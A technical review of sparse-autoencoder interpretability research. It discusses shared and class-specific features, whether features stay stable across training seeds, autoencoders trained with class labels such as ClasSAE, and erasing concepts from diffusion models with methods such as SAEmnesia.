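Adaptation raised accuracy on Flowers102 by almost 32 percentage points, while the most active features stayed nearly the same. For photographs of the king protea, the activations before and after adaptation had a correlation of 0.99. The adapted model chose the right class using the same leading features that had led the original model to a wrong one. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes which classes the existing features support, and seldom adds new features. EuroSAT is the main exception, presumably because satellite images differ so much from ordinary photographs.

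MaPLe's results on classes it didn't see during training support this conclusion. Averaged over all 11 data sets, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points on the training classes but only 0.1 points on the unseen ones. If adaptation had given the model better features for flowers or textures in general, we would expect the unseen classes to benefit too.

There are two reasons not to generalise too far. The SAE learned its features from the original CLIP, so a direction that first appeared during adaptation might not match any of them. MaPLe also leaves CLIP's weights fixed, which makes large changes to its features less likely. Flovik used ordinary fine-tuning, which can change the features themselves, and Lim and colleagues didn't test that.

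### Common evidence, confusions and shortcuts

In a classifier with a linear final layer, we can calculate what a shared feature contributes to the choice between two classes. If the feature has the amount a and the direction d, and the classes have the weights w₁ and w₂, it changes the lead of the first class over the second by

a(w₁ − w₂)·d

Suppose one unit of tower could add different amounts to three logits:

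| Added to church | Added to petrol pump | Added to chain saw | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Common evidence for churches and pumps |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Evidence for both, but mainly for pumps |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Evidence for churches, though pumps also activate it |

In the first row, the tower makes both classes more likely than a chain saw, but the classifier needs other features to choose between them. It could easily confuse the two in a photograph with a prominent tower and few other details. Shared features also complicate editing, since anyone who wants to erase the petrol pump class without making the classifier worse at recognising churches has to leave the features they share intact.

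The feature in the second row could be active more often for churches but matter more for pumps, which may also explain why Flovik's edit had an uneven effect.

A shared feature can also reveal a resemblance that the labels don't reflect. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in layer 24 of DINOv2 that responded to seven species of bird. Its coverage was only 0.119, because the smallest category containing all seven includes about 59 of ImageNet's classes. This low score makes the feature look like a poor detector of birds, but the seven species might share a colour or shape that the others lack.

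The same calculation can't identify a shortcut, because a beach and a turtle's shell could add equal amounts to the turtle logit. The beach is a shortcut because a turtle is still a turtle without it. Recognizing this requires human judgement or a test like ConceptScope's that compares pictures with the meaning of the class name.

### Co-occurrence is not reliance

ConceptScope can show that beaches are common in turtle photographs and that CLIP can match a turtle with its name even when no beach is visible. Neither result shows whether a particular classifier uses the beach. A classifier trained on the same photographs might recognise turtles by their shells and ignore the sand, or depend heavily on it.

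CLIP's comparisons with text may also be a poor guide to classifiers trained on labels. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) found that these comparisons were less vulnerable to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. One such classifier, trained to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions, relied on background features, and correcting this made it more robust. A background could therefore look unimportant in ConceptScope's scores and still matter to a classifier trained on biased photographs.

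To measure reliance, Dreyer and colleagues estimate how much an output y would fall if a feature's activation a were set to zero:

y − y(with a = 0) ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

For a linear final layer, the estimate is exact and equals a(w·d). CLIP's output isn't linear in its features, so the effect of deleting one also depends on what else is in the photograph. In a test on ImageNet, deleting the features ranked highest by the estimate first lowered CLIP's score more than deleting the most active features first, and both orders lowered it more than a random order.

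The clearest evidence that a model can fail to rely on a cue that co-occurs with a class comes from text classifiers. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradictions (odds ratio 2.86). To test whether a model uses such a cue, they had a language model rewrite the text to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the probability of the associated label fell.

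Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten cues and found that the language model BERT relied on nine of them, while a related model, RoBERTa, relied on only six. Both models had learned from the same data, so the cues were equally common for both. RoBERTa didn't use the cues for contradiction that BERT used. On a separate task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, they found cues that were correlated with the labels but none that the model relied on. Retraining the model's final layer to counter those cues didn't help.

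## Would another autoencoder find the same features?

Most of the features described so far came from a single training run. An SAE starts from random weights, so another seed could have produced a different church feature, or no tower feature.

### Why many sets of directions fit

Leaving out the constant, the decoder rebuilds an activation vector as x̂ = Df, where the columns of D are the directions and f is the code. If M is any invertible matrix, then

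(DM)(M⁻¹f) = Df

so the columns of DM rebuild the vector just as well from the code M⁻¹f. This is the ambiguity that Rocchi and colleagues describe, and reconstruction error alone can't resolve it.

The SAE's sparsity penalty can determine which directions it learns, but the result depends on the data. Let c and t be perpendicular unit vectors for church and tower. An SAE with signed codes, such as SALVE's, could use (c + t)/√2 and (c − t)/√2 instead of c and t.

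| Photograph | L1 cost with c and t | L1 cost with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Church with a tower | 2 | 1.41 |
| Church without a tower | 1 | 1.41 |
| Tower alone | 1 | 1.41 |

If the three kinds of photograph are equally common, the total penalty is lower with separate church and tower features, c and t (4), than with the mixed pair (4.24). If churches with towers are twice as common as each of the other kinds, the total is lower with the mixed pair (5.66) than with c and t (6). If they are about 1.41 times as common, the totals are equal, and the random seed could determine which pair the autoencoder learns.

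Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that only one efficient answer exists under these conditions:

- Every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K directions, none of them in a negative amount.
- The directions are distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out.
- The data contain every combination of K directions, in sufficiently varied proportions.

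The condition on 2K directions ensures that each vector has only one code with at most K entries. If two such codes gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K directions that sums to zero. When all the conditions hold, a rival set with fewer directions needs at least 2K of them for some vectors, and a rival set of the same size needs more than K.

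Imagenette doesn't meet these conditions. Its images seldom show a church and a petrol pump together, and its golf balls nearly always have dimples. No method can separate two features that always occur together. Even where a single best answer exists, training may not find it, because an SAE's loss has many local minima.

### SALVE's ten runs

The ten SAEs with nearly identical suppression curves had the same design and loss, but Flovik changed the starting weights and the order of the data for each one. Each run learned a different set of features, but the same classes were hardest to suppress.

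Features from two runs may differ less than they appear to, because the order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, and so are the signs in SALVE. The same features could therefore produce different-looking class maps. One can check this by pairing the features one-to-one across runs to maximize their total cosine similarity, ignoring signs, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. Flovik doesn't report matching features this way.

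The curves are indirect evidence that the church features match across runs. SALVE's edit depends on the absolute values in the feature's decoder column. If that column emphasised different neurons in each run, accuracy would probably fall at different edit strengths. But the curves test only the dominant features, so the tower feature could still vary.

Flovik cites *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) as evidence that SAE features are stable, but Paulo and Belrose mainly found the opposite. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both matched those of the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of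 the features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still had no match in any of the others. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single run can miss interpretable features. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

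Some other results from the cited study are more favourable to SALVE. Features agreed more across seeds in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs, in smaller SAEs than in larger ones, and after longer training. SALVE uses an L1 penalty, a small code and 1,000 passes through the data, so its main features may well be stable. But this is an argument by analogy, and the study's main result counts against it.

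### Does removing the matching feature have the same effect?

Two features can point in the same direction but respond to different parts of a picture, so someone who wants to edit a network needs to know whether matching features have the same effect. Li tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model trained on images and text.

For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Matching every sampled feature with its partner in the other four SAEs gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs. Li removed a feature's contribution at every position in the chosen layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, δ. Doing the same with the partner gave a second change, δ′. The pair passed if

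‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

with both squared lengths summed over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size only just passes. If the effects are equally large, their cosine similarity has to be at least 0.875.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
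| Average number active per position | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Matched pairs that passed | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Features that passed in all four other SAEs | 50 of 640 | 211 of 640 | 368 of 640 |

In each setting, Li also matched the features with those of SAEs whose decoder columns stayed at their random starting directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed. Li then shuffled the partners among trained features, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed either. The tolerance affected the results less than the setting did. Pass rates ranged from 7.5% to 61% across settings with a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.25, and from 16% to 75% with a tolerance of 0.5.

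This test is much stricter than a cosine similarity of 0.7. Before the later layers run, the same error for two features with decoder columns of length 1 is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of their decoder columns, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across all positions, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The best possible ratio is r = cρ, which gives an error of 1 − (cρ)². A pair with c = 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if both features respond to exactly the same things. Li's test uses the output instead, but a limit of 0.25 on this simpler error correctly predicted the result for all but 23 to 34 pairs in each setting.

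Feature splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. When Li replaced the single partner with the best weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, only 41 to 62 more pairs passed in each setting.

SALVE's nearly identical curves come from a more lenient test, which measures only how often the classifier still recognises a class. Two edits could both reduce accuracy on churches to zero while changing the other logits differently. Applying Li's test to the ten logits would show whether the church features have the same effect. SALVE's small SAE next to the final layer most resembles the setting with the 70% pass rate, but Li's settings differ in too many ways to predict SALVE's pass rate.

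### Making the features more consistent

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to make SAEs more stable by making each decoder column a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. To keep this manageable, they first reduced the data to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each column move slightly away from its average.

They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched features over four runs. The table shows their results for DINOv2.

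| SAE design | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attributed the high stability to the starting values instead. In the archetypal design, every run starts with the same cluster centres as its decoder columns, so the runs agree perfectly before training begins. They repeated the comparison with DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, this time giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting columns. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so lower values mean more agreement.

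| SAE design | Starting columns | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 |

When runs shared the same start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. In a language model, Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different starting columns in each run. After training on 50 million words and word pieces, the distance from a feature to the nearest one in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. These experiments are small, covering one class of images and one layer of one language model, but they make it unlikely that tying columns to the data explains the stability. A shared start makes a result repeatable, as fixing the seed would, but agreement between runs that begin with the same features is poor evidence that the network determines those features.

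Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement when the mean of the data is far from zero. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but after adding (10, 10) to both, their cosine similarity is 0.995. DINOv2's cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.298, which fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues describe standardising their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The penultimate activations of Flovik's ResNet-18 are never negative, so their mean is also far from zero, and a comparison of SALVE's runs would need to subtract it too.

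Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, returned to classical sparse coding because they suspected that an encoder's imprecise codes push the decoder columns in different directions in each run. Their method, ConSDL, searches for each code separately, then undoes shrinkage by readjusting the active entries without the L1 penalty. It then updates the decoder columns, with an extra penalty if two features that are active together have nearly the same direction.

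Choi and colleagues compared three seeds in each of 36 configurations, covering CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models. The average similarity of matched decoder columns was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The average correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.78, which is 35.9% higher than the average of the six designs and 13.3% higher than the best. The larger improvement was therefore in how similarly matched features respond to inputs. Searching for every code makes training require more computation.

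On artificial data with known features, ConSDL recovered them almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs also did well when there were few features. With 3,072 equally common features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE's columns had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but with 12,288 features this fell to 0.18. Runs that produced more similar features also tended to be closer to the true features, which supports using similarity between runs as a rough guide when the true features are unknown.

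However, agreement can be misleading when an SAE has many copies of the same feature. In one test on CLIP, ConSDL without the penalty on similar directions had an agreement score of 0.85 for its columns, but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates. With the penalty, only one near-duplicate remained and the score fell to 0.78.

### Are class-defining features more stable?

None of these studies reports stability separately for class-defining and shared features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature in one SAE had a match, defined as a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other 95. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

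Stable features were active on 0.44% of words and word pieces on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Removing stable features also made the reconstructed activations and next-word predictions worse than removing unstable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for the difference in frequency. This suggests that SALVE's class-defining features should be more stable than its tower feature, since they are stronger and probably active more often. But Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched features that were active more often than features present in every run, so frequency doesn't reliably predict stability.

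Shared features aren't necessarily unstable. In GPT-2, stable features more often represented phrases or broad groups of meanings, while unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words. By analogy, a feature that responds to all dogs might be more stable than one for a rare breed. The tower feature's weakness seems a better reason to doubt its stability than its being shared by two classes.

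Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes within the same region. In Flovik's classifier, one run might learn a tower feature, while another might learn one feature for towers against the sky and another for tall, narrow shapes. The classifier would hold the same information in both cases, but only the first run would have a feature that fits the name "Tower Feature".

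Flovik's ten SAEs could provide a direct test. After matching features across the SAEs, one could compare how similar the ten church features are to one another with how similar the ten tower features are, and repeat this for the other classes and shared details.

### Do the features belong to the network or to the data?

Even if every SAE found the same features, those features might reflect the photographs more than the classifier. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs on the same language models with five different collections of text. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the features matched. For PCA directions, the figure was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. SAE features carry over to new data much better than PCA directions, but many still depend on the data. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between training runs that would occur even with the same text.

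SALVE trained its SAE only on activations from Imagenette. If the ResNet-18 still has a direction for lighthouses from its ImageNet training, an SAE trained on these ten classes is unlikely to learn it. The church and tower features describe how the classifier represents Imagenette images, so they are at best a small selection of what it can represent.

Flovik's experiments with different classifiers are better evidence that the network matters. Flovik fine-tuned several ResNet-18s on Imagenette with different starting points and training settings. The classes that were hardest to suppress differed between classifiers but stayed the same when only the SAE's seed changed. The photographs all came from the same collection, so they alone can't explain the difference.

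Batch size had a particularly strong effect, since some classes resisted suppression only when the batches were large. Flovik suspects that large batches entangle the features by leading to sharper minima of the classifier's loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. Flovik measured neither the sharpness nor the entanglement. A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier made fewer updates with large batches, so its classes gathered less tightly around their centres. If the number of passes through the data stayed the same, batches of 64 gave only an eighth as many updates as batches of 8. Training with both batch sizes for the same number of updates would help to separate these explanations.

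A more basic control is to train an SAE on an untrained network. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 using language models with random weights, and automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of the features. This can happen because a random network tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so an SAE can pick up patterns that were already in the data. For example, white, round objects on green backgrounds might form a recognisable group even in an untrained image network.

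Convincing top photographs are therefore weak evidence that a classifier learned a concept. One could test this for SALVE by giving a ResNet-18 random weights, training only its final layer on Imagenette, and then training an SAE on its penultimate activations. If that SAE also had one dominant feature for each class, the pattern would depend little on what the classifier had learned. That result seems unlikely, because an untrained network hasn't learned to give photographs of the same class similar activations, but the SAE might well still find some texture or colour features.

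In a related control, Li's study trained SAEs on random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed the test, so these simple statistics can't explain why so many removals carried over. But the vision models were fully trained, so the control doesn't separate the effect of what they had learned from the effect of patterns in the photographs.

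### What "model-native" can still mean

In its weakest sense, "model-native" applies to every SAE feature, even those from a random network, because every SAE learns from activations. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide activation space, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

A stronger sense of "model-native" would require a feature to reappear with other seeds, have the same effect on the output each time, and depend on what the network learned. SALVE's church feature meets part of this standard. Suppressing it had almost the same effect on accuracy across ten runs, and the suppression results changed when Flovik trained the classifier differently. The tower feature hasn't passed either test. Until someone finds it in other runs, "model-native" describes where its data came from, and its direction may be specific to one autoencoder.

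## What changes when class labels guide the learning?

SALVE's autoencoder never receives the class labels, so Flovik had to find the church feature after training by comparing class averages. A researcher who knows which classes matter can instead use the labels during training and require the features to fit them. This can make the features easier to find and edit, but a close match between features and classes may then come from the labels rather than from the network.

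### A separate set of directions for each class

Researchers built class structure into sparse codes before SAEs became popular. *Class Specific or Shared?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off in this work. Learning a separate set of directions for each class captures what is typical of that class, but stores patterns that classes share several times. A single set for all classes avoids this repetition but describes the details within each class less accurately.

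Vu and Monga (2016), in *Fast Low-rank Shared Dictionary Learning for Image Classification*, reserve a block of directions for each class and add one block for all of them. If y is a vector that describes an image of class c, they want

y ≈ D_c x_c + D₀x₀

where D_c is the block for class c, D₀ is the shared block, and x_c and x₀ are the parts of the code that belong to them. Their loss has four terms:

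loss = ½F + λ₁(sum of the absolute values of the codes) + ½λ₂G + η‖D₀‖*

F adds up three errors for each image:

‖y − (all blocks together)‖² + ‖y − D_c x_c − D₀x₀‖² + (squared contributions of the other classes' blocks)

The middle error is small only if the block for the image's class and the shared block can rebuild the image without the other classes' blocks. G keeps the codes of each class close together, pushes the class averages apart, and keeps every image's shared code x₀ near a common average. The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of D₀, and it limits how many independent directions the shared block has. Without this limit, the shared block could absorb the features that distinguish the classes and, in the worst case, represent every image by itself.

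Vu and Monga classify a new image by subtracting the shared block's contribution, D₀x₀, and looking for the class whose block best rebuilds the rest and whose average code is nearest to the image's code. The shared block is therefore meant for things that all classes contain in similar amounts. A tower wouldn't fit there, because its entry in the shared code would be large for churches and some petrol pumps but zero for golf balls. The method would have to store the tower in both the church block and the petrol pump block.

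CRAFT, a later method for explaining finished classifiers, also treats each class separately. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, take the photographs that a classifier assigns to one class, cut them into crops, and collect the crops' activation vectors as the rows of a matrix A. They then look for two smaller matrices, U and W, that have no negative entries and minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U lists the amounts of the concepts in one crop. For the class "chain saw", the concepts from a ResNet-50 looked like the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the most of it and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, where neural collapse has blended the concepts less.

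CRAFT groups the photographs by the classifier's predictions, not by the correct labels, so it can explain mistakes. When the network labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants. But because CRAFT runs on one class at a time, it would produce two unconnected directions for vegetation behind chain saws and vegetation behind golf balls. Someone could compare the directions afterwards, but the factorisation itself can't find a feature that several classes share.

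### How ClasSAE assigns classes to features

Stępień and colleagues designed ClasSAE to allow for such features. It trains an ordinary SAE together with a matrix that has a row for each feature and a column for each class. An entry near 1 means the feature belongs to the class, and an entry near 0 means it doesn't.

ClasSAE limits the total of these entries, because otherwise every feature could belong to every class. The main experiments used 16,384 features and 1,000 classes, and the entries had to add up to 40 times the number of features. Training determines each feature's share of this total, called its budget. The budget is roughly the number of classes the feature belongs to, so a feature with a budget of 12 belongs to about twelve classes. A soft version of the TopK rule assigns each feature's budget to the classes with the highest values in its row, while still giving gradients for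 the others.

The next step links the matrix to the photographs. For each photograph, let p be close to 1 for the features that the encoder selects and close to 0 for the rest, and let k be the number selected. The agreement score for class c is

s_c = (p₁M₁c + p₂M₂c + …) / k

The agreement score for class c is the fraction of the photograph's selected features that belong to class c. The loss is the reconstruction error, plus a small term that discourages dead features, minus 0.2 times the agreement score for the correct class.

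An invented example with five features and three classes shows how this works. The encoder selects two features for every photograph, and the table lists how often it selects each one.

| Feature | Church | Petrol pump | Golf ball | Classes assigned with a total budget of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Church |
| Tower | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Church, petrol pump |
| Pump | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Petrol pump |
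| Ball | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Golf ball |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Golf ball |

A church photograph with the church and tower features has a church score of 1 and a petrol pump score of ½. If the church stands on a lawn and the encoder selects church and grass instead, the photograph scores ½ for church and ½ for golf ball. Training can raise the church score by assigning the grass feature to churches too, which uses some of the budget, or by changing the encoder so that a feature assigned to churches replaces grass in the code. The replacement improves the agreement but loses information about the lawn, so the reconstruction gets worse.

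### Why the best assignment is a threshold

The last column of the table follows from maximizing the average agreement score while the encoder stays fixed. The score is then proportional to the sum of M times the rate in the table, over all pairs of a feature and a class. Each M lies between 0 and 1 and their total is fixed, so the best choice is to set M to 1 for the pairs with the highest rates until the budget runs out. A budget of 6 includes towers on petrol pumps (rate 0.5) but not grass (rate 0.4). The tower feature therefore gets two classes and every other feature gets one, without any extra rule about how much to share.

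As with the recall cut-off described earlier, a common cut-off on these rates gives each feature its own cut-off on pointwise mutual information (PMI). With a common cut-off of 0.45, the PMI cut-off is

ln(0.45 / overall rate)

The cut-off is 0.12 for the tower feature, which the encoder selects for 40% of photographs, and −0.11 for the grass feature, which it selects for 50%. Grass has a PMI of −0.22 with petrol pumps, which is below even the lower of these cut-offs.

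Stępień and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed encoder and the same number of selected features for every photograph, but in training the encoder changes along with the matrix. The proof also predicts that rare features lose all their classes. The researchers didn't observe this and are unsure why.

The experiments also use a different agreement loss, which turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities and rewards a high probability for the correct class. Under this loss, a feature that belonged to every class would raise all the scores equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. The loss should therefore discourage assigning constant features to classes, whereas a simple cut-off on the rates would assign them to every class.

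### What ClasSAE gains and loses

Stępień and colleagues trained each SAE design with five seeds on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs. They tested three versions of ClasSAE. The soft and hard versions both select features as BatchTopK does but use different gradients, and the third uses an L1 penalty instead. As a control, they trained the soft version with shuffled class labels. The table shows average results on photographs not used in training.

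| SAE | Variance explained | Features that ever fire | Agreement of class assignments | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 71.3% | 0.410 | 0.2% |
| Standard L1 | 89.9% | 67.1% | 0.555 | 76.0% |
| ClasSAE, soft | 93.4% | 100% | 0.822 | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE, hard | 91.0% | 100% | 0.847 | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE, L1 | 86.4% | 100% | 0.851 | 79.9% |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 52.2% | 0.017 | 0.1% |

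The labels make the reconstruction worse. The soft version leaves 6.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK. With shuffled labels, the soft version leaves 2.3% unexplained, so the extra error comes from fitting real classes and not from the method's added components.

The fourth column repeats the earlier comparison of each feature's classes in the training and validation photographs, this time using cosine similarity. ClasSAE improves most on this measure, probably in part because all its features fire on the validation photographs.

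The improvement in classification is smaller than it may seem. The version with the highest accuracy, 79.9%, has the worst reconstruction, and the soft version does slightly worse than a standard SAE. To classify a photograph, Stępień and colleagues pick the class with the highest agreement score. They trained ClasSAE's matrix for this purpose, but calculated the standard SAE's from PMI after training. Given that advantage, the best version's lead of 3.9 percentage points over the standard SAE is modest. BatchTopK's accuracy is only 0.2% because this way of scoring doesn't suit it. Its code explains 97.3% of the variance, so it must contain more information about the classes than that accuracy suggests.

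### Why small edits hardly work

Stępień and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each of 50 classes. They then removed the features most closely tied to one class and measured how much this damaged that class's classifier compared with the others. A high score means the edit mostly affected the intended class.

| Features removed | BatchTopK | Standard L1 | ClasSAE, soft | ClasSAE, hard |
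|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.428 | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| 200 | 0.266 | 0.465 | 0.471 | 0.479 |
| 600 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 0.513 | 0.517 |

ClasSAE does badly when only 20 features are removed, probably because it spreads each class over many features. With 16,384 features and 40 classes per feature, each class has about 655 features on average, so removing 20 leaves 97% of them in place. BatchTopK concentrates each class in fewer features, so removing 600 features probably damages many other classes as well.

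The comparison changes when each design is measured at its best instead of at 600 features. BatchTopK's best score is 0.450, with 20 features, and the hard version of ClasSAE reaches 0.517 with 600. The labels make the edits somewhat more selective, but they don't narrow the church features to a few that a researcher could inspect and switch off. A smaller budget might do that, but Stępień and colleagues used 40 throughout.

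### Erasing a class without its shared features

Using the class assignments, we might be able to erase a class with few side effects by removing only the features that belong to no other class. In the three-neuron example, removing the church feature from a church with a tower leaves just the tower, and the column-shaped petrol pump, (2, 1, 5), doesn't change. If we removed the tower feature too, the pump would become (2, 0, 4), the same vector as a low pump, and a classifier that relied on the tower might no longer recognise it.

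This only works if the class has enough features of its own. Stępień and colleagues don't report how many features belong to exactly one class, and with an average of 40 classes per feature there may not be many.

The unlearning test weakens each feature according to how active it is and how closely it is tied to the class, instead of removing exclusive features. The general formula measures that tie with PMI, though ClasSAE uses its own matrix. With 1,000 equally common classes, a feature that fires for only one has a PMI of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, with that class. A feature that ten classes share equally has a PMI of ln 100, or about 4.6, with each of them. The PMI version would therefore still weaken the shared feature two-thirds as much as an equally active exclusive one.

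Stępień and colleagues trained one linear classifier for all the classes on the SAE's reconstructions. They then compared erasing a class using the correct PMI scores with erasing it after shuffling those scores among the features tied to the class. The middle column shows how much more the correct scores reduced accuracy on the erased class than the shuffled scores did.

| SAE | Extra loss of accuracy on the erased class | Loss of accuracy on the other classes |
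|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −28.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Standard L1 | 22.4 points | 5.5 points |
| ClasSAE, soft | 81.6 points | 2.3 points |
| ClasSAE, hard | 81.6 points | 1.1 points |
| ClasSAE, L1 | 80.3 points | 0.2 points |

The middle column shows how much more accuracy the erased class lost under the correct edit than under the shuffled one, not its total loss. A design could score near zero because both edits erased the class completely or because neither did. ClasSAE's difference of more than 80 points is possible only if the correct edit removed most of the accuracy and the shuffled one removed little, so its ranking of the features must matter. The other classes lost little accuracy.

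It is less clear that the edit succeeded because it spared shared features, since no experiment compared removing only a class's exclusive features with removing all its features. Low side effects are also a weak test, as logit masking showed. A stricter test would measure how much erasing a class harms the classes that share the most features with it, such as petrol pumps when churches are erased.

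### One feature for each concept

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses labels more strictly and gives each concept a single feature. The method is for diffusion models, which generate pictures from text by removing noise in many small steps. It aims to stop the model from drawing a particular thing, such as bears, while the model continues to draw everything else.

They start with an SAE trained without labels and find the feature that responds most selectively to each concept. They then continue training with an extra loss for every concept c in the picture:

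−ln σ(v_c)

Here v_c is the value of the concept's feature before the TopK cut, and the function σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the feature is strongly positive. It doesn't directly penalize the feature for also responding to other pictures. That is left to an L1 penalty and a term that discourages correlations between object features and artistic-style features.

After training, the feature for flowers had a selectivity score of 0.040, whereas no feature had scored above 0.017 before. To erase a concept, Cassano and colleagues multiply its feature by a negative number. They need to try only seven strengths. An earlier method, SAeUron, uses an SAE trained without labels and needed 210 combinations of strengths and numbers of features.

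On a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, SAEmnesia erased the intended object in 94.7% of cases, compared with 87.2% for SAeUron. It also better preserved the other objects (91.4% against 85.6%) and the styles (88.5% against 74.1%). When erasing nine objects one after another, SAEmnesia succeeded in 92.4% of cases, but accuracy on everything else fell to 60.9%. SAeUron did worse on both, at 64% and 48.4%. Having a separate feature for each concept reduces interference but doesn't prevent it. Similar objects still affect each other because the penalty on correlations applies only between objects and styles.

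A class list also omits most shared parts. If "church" and "petrol pump" are on the list but "tower" isn't, SAEmnesia could still represent towers with one of its unassigned features. But the loss rewards the church feature for responding to the whole class, so that feature may also come to represent parts of churches. ClasSAE can assign one tower feature to both classes.

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) attributes the unwanted side effects of erasing a concept mainly to shared features. For example, when SAeUron erases cartoon-style dogs, it also damages cartoon-style flowers. The paper's method, SAEParate, lets a concept use many features but compares overall activation patterns. It makes the patterns for pictures of the same concept more alike and the patterns for pictures of different concepts less alike,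 even if the pictures have the same style.

This may well make it easier to erase one combination. But both kinds of picture share the cartoon style, and an SAE that learns different patterns for them can hide that. Removing the overlap would therefore discard some of the information a person needs to understand how classes are related.

### Finding a feature is easier than using it

Cassano and Renzulli, who led the work on SAEmnesia, later found a serious problem with its edits. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), they and their colleagues used a vision-language model to look for visible defects, such as large grey patches. The model found defects in 2% of ordinary pictures, 57% of SAeUron's and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's. In a smaller sample, people saw defects in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the model found them in 39.5%.

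The likely cause is that multiplying a feature by a large negative number produces activations unlike those the diffusion model normally computes. The benchmark didn't detect this problem because it counts horses as successfully erased even when the picture is too damaged for anyone to recognise one.

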